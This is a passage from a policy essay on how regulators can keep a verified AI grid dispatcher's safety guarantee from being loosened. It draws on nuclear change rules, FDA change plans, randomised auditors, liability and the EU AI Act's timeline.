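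An expensive backup gives the operator a reason to avoid using it. Suppose the backup dispatcher needs four extra gas plants, each costing £38,750 an hour, Bell's figure for 250 megawatts. Twenty hours a year would cost £3.1 million. If 19 in 20 of those hours followed false alarms, £2.9 million of that would be wasted, and the operator would have a good argument for a less sensitive monitor. Worry about false alarms also led Uber to delay its cars' emergency braking.

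It is better to find out why false alarms happen than to relax the threshold. The first edition of the IEC standard required plants to monitor the causes of false trips. A grid operator that did the same might find that two bad sensors caused most of its false alarms. Replacing those sensors would save nearly as much as relaxing the threshold, without delaying real alarms.

Engineers can also make the fallback less drastic by giving the system several levels of backup, a possibility Dalrymple and colleagues mention. On a grid, a small mismatch between model and measurements might only reduce the permitted load on nearby lines by 5 per cent, while a large one would start the gas plants. But more levels mean more thresholds for the operator to dispute.

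A backup that rarely runs may also fail when the grid needs it. Process plants address this with periodic proof tests of the whole safety system, from sensor to valve. A grid operator could run its backup for a few scheduled hours each month. The tests would cost money, but the operator could plan for them, and its engineers would get used to working with the backup.

### What exists in late 2026

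Most of these methods exist as products in other fields, but their use to protect a verified AI controller is still mostly a proposal.

| Method | Existing products | Use with a verified AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that checks before acting | Interlocks with fixed conditions | Proposal |
| Automatic backup | Auto GCAS in aircraft | Prototypes, mostly in simulation |
| Expiring permission | Website security certificates | Proposal |
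| Remote attestation | Security chips in computers | Research on linking a proof to the running system |
| Public change record | Logs of website certificates | Proposal, with version-control tools in development |
| Several key-holders | The master key for internet domain names | Proposal |
| Managed bypass | Process plants | Proposal |

A gate's software may be easier to secure than its hardware. Ammann reports that formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that some components their plan needs "don't yet exist", and listed a framework for provably compliant hardware among the problems still to solve.

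An operator could introduce a change record, several key-holders and a managed override without new hardware. Gates would take much longer, because engineers would have to replace or modify control units at every large power station and substation. For years, some equipment would still accept commands by the old route, as the Rotterdam furnace did after the company added its timer.

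## Which rules and incentives keep a guarantee binding?

Technical locks stop an operator from changing a specification alone or in secret, but the key-holders can still agree to weaken it, and they may even be right to do so at the time. In what economists call the commitment problem, a regulator can sincerely plan to refuse a looser limit and then find, a few years later, that approving it has become the sensible choice.

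### Rules that become tempting to drop

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built there, and the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

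At each date, the government in this example makes the best choice given what has already happened. The problem arises without short-sightedness or corruption, because people made their earlier decisions by predicting that choice. Kydland and Prescott show that choosing this way is harmless only if the later policy doesn't affect earlier decisions or those decisions don't affect society. Patents raise the same issue. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if a government always did that, there would soon be few new inventions.

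The same thing could happen on a power grid. Suppose a company can build a data centre for £200 million beside a line that is allowed to carry up to 900 megawatts. The data centre would be worth £300 million once running, but only if the limit were raised to 950 megawatts. Raising it would increase the risk of blackouts, at a cost of £150 million to other people.

| | Before construction | After construction |
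|---|---|---|
| Value of the data centre | £300 million | £300 million |
| Cost of building it | −£200 million | Already spent |
| Cost of the added blackout risk | −£150 million | −£150 million |
| Net benefit of a looser limit | −£50 million | £150 million |

The regulator should refuse the project before construction but approve it once it is built. If the company builds, it gains £100 million if the regulator approves and loses £200 million if the regulator refuses, so it will build if it thinks the chance of approval is above two-thirds. If the regulator is known for judging each request on its merits, the company will expect approval and build, and the regulator will then approve a project that should not exist. Commercial success makes this worse because more customers come to depend on the capacity.

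Researchers have studied commitment mostly from the investor's side. A company that has laid telephone cables cannot take them elsewhere, so it fears that the government will later force its prices down. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and Britain. It found that many kinds of regulation worked well as long as something restrained officials from making arbitrary decisions, and that this restraint might require inflexible rules.

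Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* describes two ways to restrain officials. Jamaica put its rules in a detailed licence, which the government could not change on its own. Chile passed a very explicit electricity law and spread ownership widely, so many people had an interest in keeping the system. Both methods limit a regulator's ability to respond to new technology. Spiller also warns that Jamaica's licence might not last, because its high guaranteed return and long monopoly could tempt a later government to renegotiate.

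These lessons apply only partly to safety. If a government breaks the terms of an investor's licence, the investor has enough money at stake to sue. A safety limit protects millions of customers who each have little at stake, while the company that could best afford a lawsuit wants the limit gone. Another party, such as a publicly funded consumer body, would need the right to challenge any loosening of the limit in court. A long licence could also keep in place a limit that turned out to be too loose. The licence should therefore require the regulator to follow a procedure before loosening a limit, but leave it free to tighten one.

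### Which changes need permission

Nuclear plants change constantly, and reviewing every new valve would leave a regulator little time for other work. American plant owners may therefore make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They need approval first if a change would alter the technical specifications in their licence or meet any of the eight conditions in 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*).

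Four of the conditions require a plant's owner to get approval for a change that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or an equipment failure. Two more cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a failure with a new result. The owner also needs approval to exceed or alter a design limit on the barriers that contain radioactive material, or to depart from the method of analysis used in the plant's safety report.

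The condition on methods would be the most useful one for a verified grid. A nuclear plant owner may not adopt a different method unless the NRC has approved it for that use, and may adjust the existing method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative. Under a similar rule, JPMorgan would have needed approval to switch to a model that halved its measured risk, and a grid operator would need approval to narrow the surge range in its world model. Neither would need approval to adopt a more pessimistic model.

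The main weakness is that the owner decides whether a change meets the conditions. The owner has to record its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so a mistaken judgement could stand for a long time. Small increases can accumulate, because the safety report used for comparison already includes the owner's earlier changes. A grid regulator should also require a comparison with the last version that the regulator approved.

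The NRC has loosened this test too. The old wording covered any change by which the probability of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, that included even the most trivial increase. The NRC proposed the "minimal increase" wording (NRC, 1998) and later made it final (NRC, 1999). This spared both sides a lot of pointless paperwork but left more to owners' judgement. A grid rule could replace "minimal" with a number, such as a total increase of 1 per cent in modelled risk since the last approval.

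When an owner applies for approval of a change, the NRC considers whether it would involve "a significant reduction in a margin of safety", in the words of FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*. If the change raises no such concern, the NRC can approve it before holding a public hearing. A grid regulator could likewise approve small changes quickly and make large ones wait until opponents have had a chance to respond.

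AI medical devices pose a harder problem, because their makers expect to keep improving the software. Since 2022, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan for a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might retrain a program that finds strokes in brain scans, provided the new version still finds 95 per cent of the strokes in an agreed set of test scans.

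Such a plan commits the company to a test before it knows the results. But a company that can keep retrying may pass by luck. If each of 20 unsatisfactory versions has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data. On a grid, a plan could let the operator raise a line's rating on cool days using an agreed formula, but it should not let the operator narrow the surge range just because there have been no recent surges.

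### Auditors the operator does not choose

Rules on changes achieve little if nobody notices unapproved changes. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, provides unusually good evidence on how to get honest inspections. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure their emissions. Auditors could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports, but the plants chose and paid them.

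Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly chose half of them for the new system, under which:

- each plant had to use an auditor selected at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements;
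- a separate agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning;
- in the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked compliant without attracting attention. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors probably never took them.

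Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, even though the regulator had not tightened the pollution standard. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

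Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Still, repeating the readings must have made cheating riskier. If the agency independently rechecks one reading in five, an auditor who submits ten false readings has an 11 per cent chance that none is rechecked.

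A world model is harder to audit than a chimney because a second team can measure the same smoke, but nobody can directly measure whether the model's range for rare surges is wide enough. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that could help, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A grid regulator could insert a known fault, such as a failure rate that is too low, into the copy of the model it gives an auditor, and stop using auditors who miss such faults.

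The regulator should also decide what the auditor examines. NESO paid Accenture for a narrow review of its frequency model, and that review was less critical than Bell's review for Ofgem. Two reviews are too few to show that payment made the difference, but the contrast is consistent with the results from Gujarat.

### Making the operator pay

Governments could also make the operator liable for the damage a blackout causes. This may not be enough, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

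In the margin model, a company that was liable for the full £2 billion cost of an outage, and could pay it, would choose the margin that is best for society, 9.2 points. If it had only £400 million in assets, it would choose 6 points, and the yearly risk of an outage would be 1 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. A parent company could weaken the incentive further by running the grid through a subsidiary with few assets.

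Compulsory insurance can restore an operator's incentive to maintain its guarantee, but only if the premium depends on the operator's safety margin. A law that required insurance should therefore give the insurer access to the specification and the world model, and leave the operator to pay a substantial part of any loss.

A single insurer might be unwilling to cover a national blackout. American nuclear reactor owners handle a similar problem by sharing the risk. Each buys insurance up to a set amount, and all of them contribute if an accident at any plant costs more. Together this provides more than $16 billion for victims. Because a careless owner's competitors would pay most of the bill, owners have a reason to inspect one another, which they have done through a joint body since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The law also caps their total liability, so losses above the cap give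 them no further incentive to prevent accidents.

Fines, like liability, are limited by what a company can pay, but better audits can reduce the fine needed. Suppose the company could gain £22 million a year, as in the margin model, by secretly loosening its limit. If auditors had a 50 per cent chance of catching it each year, a fine of just over £44 million would deter it. If they had a 5 per cent chance, the fine would have to exceed £440 million, which is more than the company owns.

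Liability has another weakness on a verified grid. After a blackout, the operator would point out that the regulator had approved its specification and that its certificate was valid. If a court accepted this defence, the operator would have no reason to report a flaw it noticed in the world model. The law could instead make the operator pay for any damage its controller caused, even if it had complied with the rules.

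### Who sets the limit

A regulator may be reluctant to enforce a limit if it is also responsible for the industry's growth. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The US Minerals Management Service sold offshore oil drilling rights, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the government divided these tasks among three agencies.

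The evidence for separating safety regulation from industry promotion is historical and fairly weak. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet it let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running in 2001. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi 2005) finds that European governments created independent regulators partly to make their commitments credible when they privatised utilities. This helps explain why such agencies spread, but it does not show that they resist pressure to loosen safety limits.

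Separation also has a drawback, because officials will tend to be too strict if the public blames them for blackouts but never thanks them for low bills. One remedy is to let independent experts estimate the risk and have someone else decide how much to accept. Ammann wants people affected by a specification to deliberate over acceptable risk, and suggests mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences when those preferences are only partly known.

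In the margin model, a panel of households, hospitals and businesses might compare a margin of 6 points with one of 9.2. The larger margin would cost £6.4 million more a year, or 64p for each of ten million households, and would reduce expected outage losses by £16 million. If the panel chose the larger margin, the regulator would have a fixed standard of one major outage in 500 years. Bell found that Britain's frequency rules lacked such a standard.

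An operator could meet any standard on paper by making its world model more optimistic, so the regulator also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the model, like the Basel output floor. It could, for example, forbid any load more than 15 per cent above a line's fixed rating. A line rated at 1,000 megawatts that could safely carry 1,220 on a 15°C day would then be allowed to carry only 1,150. That leaves 70 megawatts of safe capacity unused, but it also limits how much the operator can gain from an overly optimistic model.

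### Arguments and near misses

A safety case must include evidence for each assumption, so it can explain why the ranges in the world model are wide enough, which a proof certificate doesn't do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. For a grid dispatcher, the objective might be at most one major outage in 500 years. The certificate would be part of the argument, and records of what causes surges part of the evidence. The scope would state which plants, lines and customers the model covers.

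Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a failure known as "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve a decision already made. They object that many safety cases for frontier AI justify a finished system at the point of release, whereas engineers are supposed to develop the case from the start of design until the system is retired.

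An operator can reduce this danger by updating the safety case whenever measurements contradict the model. A reviewer should also try to refute the safety case. For the surge range, the reviewer might ask what would happen if two factories restarted at the same moment after a power cut.

Some of the best evidence about a system comes from people who work with it, but they may stay quiet if they fear punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes their names, and a person who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. These reports can reveal a hazard before it causes a crash, but they can't be used to measure how common the hazard is because reporting is voluntary.

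On a verified grid, automatic logs would count overloads and overrides more reliably than people could. Confidential reports would be more useful for events the logs don't record, such as a manager asking engineers to leave awkward data out of a safety case. Protection for people who file these reports should cover honest mistakes, but it should not let a company escape a fine for deliberately bypassing the verifier.

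### When a limit is too strict

Rules that are hard to change can also do harm. NESO estimates that if Britain had kept its minimum inertia at 140 GVA·s, frequency control would have cost about £350 million a year more than at 102 GVA·s, with almost no reduction in risk. People also bypass limits that make their work impossible, as the German surveys of machine guards found. Kydland and Prescott's case for fixed rules is strongest when policymakers can work out a good rule in advance, which nobody can do for a grid whose equipment will change in unknown ways.

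A government can commit to a procedure for changing a limit instead of to a fixed number. Before collecting any evidence, the operator would state what evidence would justify a looser limit, and the regulator would approve that test. If the evidence met the test, the regulator would loosen the limit in stages, and the change would lapse after three years unless the operator showed that the evidence still held. To tighten the limit, the regulator would act the same day and hear objections afterwards.

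How long a review should take depends on how much the delay costs and how much loss the review is likely to prevent. Suppose a proposed loosening is worth £10 million a year, so a six-month review costs £5 million. If one proposal in ten is unsafe and would cause £200 million of expected losses before anyone noticed, a review that catches half of the unsafe ones saves an average of £10 million per proposal. If only one in fifty is unsafe, the saving falls to £2 million, and a shorter review would be better.

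A regulator can tighten a limit quickly only if customers can cope with the change. Once a data centre depended on the line's extra 50 megawatts, its owner would fight losing them, and the regulator would face the flood-plain problem again. The operator could avoid this by selling the extra capacity only under contracts that let it cut the supply whenever the limit tightens. Customers would pay less for this power, and those who needed a reliable supply would build elsewhere or install their own backup. The regulator could then restore the old limit without ruining anyone who had relied on the new one.

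### What European law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in infrastructure do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

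The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the reform merely bought time. Her criticism supports simpler rules, but the delay gives operators another year without the existing ones.

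The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains that the rules, once they apply, will require risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping. They cover AI that serves as a "safety component" in running road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The 2026 regulation excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as "performance optimisation", but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

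A grid dispatcher could fall inside or outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Its purpose is to find the cheapest schedule, but a failure could cut the power to a hospital. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, which fits a runtime monitor better than a dispatcher. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" into the high-risk category. An operator would therefore have some room to argue that the high-risk rules don't cover its main controller.

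Even when the EU AI Act's rules cover an infrastructure system, the provider, usually the company that developed it, does its own assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, no outside assessor is needed, though the Commission can require one later. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* defines as a change of purpose or any change that may affect compliance with the Act. Narrowing the range of surges that a guarantee covers might count, but the provider would decide whether it did and, if so, would do the new assessment itself.

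Systems that keep learning after release have an exemption for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. This resembles the FDA's change plans, except that for infrastructure no outside body has to approve the plan.

The Act also has a grace period, and the 2026 regulation clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. An operator could therefore install a controller before December 2027 and loosen it later through small changes to its settings. Existing grid security rules still apply to the controller, since they limit what happens on the grid whether a person or a program chooses the schedule.

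### A package for the grid

A regulator that wanted to keep a verified dispatcher's guarantee binding would need to cover every route by which the operator could loosen it.

| Route | What blocks it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the specification | Prior approval of any version that allows schedules the last approved one ruled out | No version ever covered the harm |
| Narrowing the world model | Prior approval, a safety case, randomly assigned auditors and a cap on loads | The operator and the auditor share a mistake |
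| Raising the permitted risk or shortening its period | A yearly risk level set by a public panel | The panel accepts too much risk |
| Bypassing the verifier | Technical locks, audits of commands, fines and confidential reports | Some equipment has no lock |
| Using the controller on a changed grid | Expiring certificates and an updated safety case | Nobody notices the change |
| Lobbying the regulator | Published reasons, a waiting period and a consumer body that can appeal | The government changes the law |

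Suppose the company from the margin model runs the dispatcher, stands to gain £22 million a year from a smaller margin, and asks to narrow the surge range after a thousand quiet days. The change would lower the modelled risk, so it needs approval. The regulator refuses because the safety case lists the steelworks as the main cause of large surges, and the steelworks is still open.

The company could make the change secretly, but it cannot choose the auditor who will compare its model with the approved version. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a £60 million fine, the expected fine would be £30 million, which is more than the £22 million the company would gain. It could also ask the panel to accept more outages in return for lower bills. That request would be legitimate, and the people affected by the outages would help decide it.

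When the steelworks closes, the company applies again and succeeds. It sells the extra 50 megawatts under contracts that let it cut the supply. No data centre has been built on the assumption that the looser limit is permanent.

Even if the whole package cost £10 million a year, that would be much less than the £280 million a year that society would lose in the margin model if the company got the margin it wanted. A regulator that could afford only part of the package should start with prior approval of model changes and auditors whom the operator does not choose. Nuclear regulators have long experience with prior approval, and experimental evidence supports using auditors the operator does not choose. Together, these measures address unannounced changes to a world model, which customers have almost no chance of noticing.
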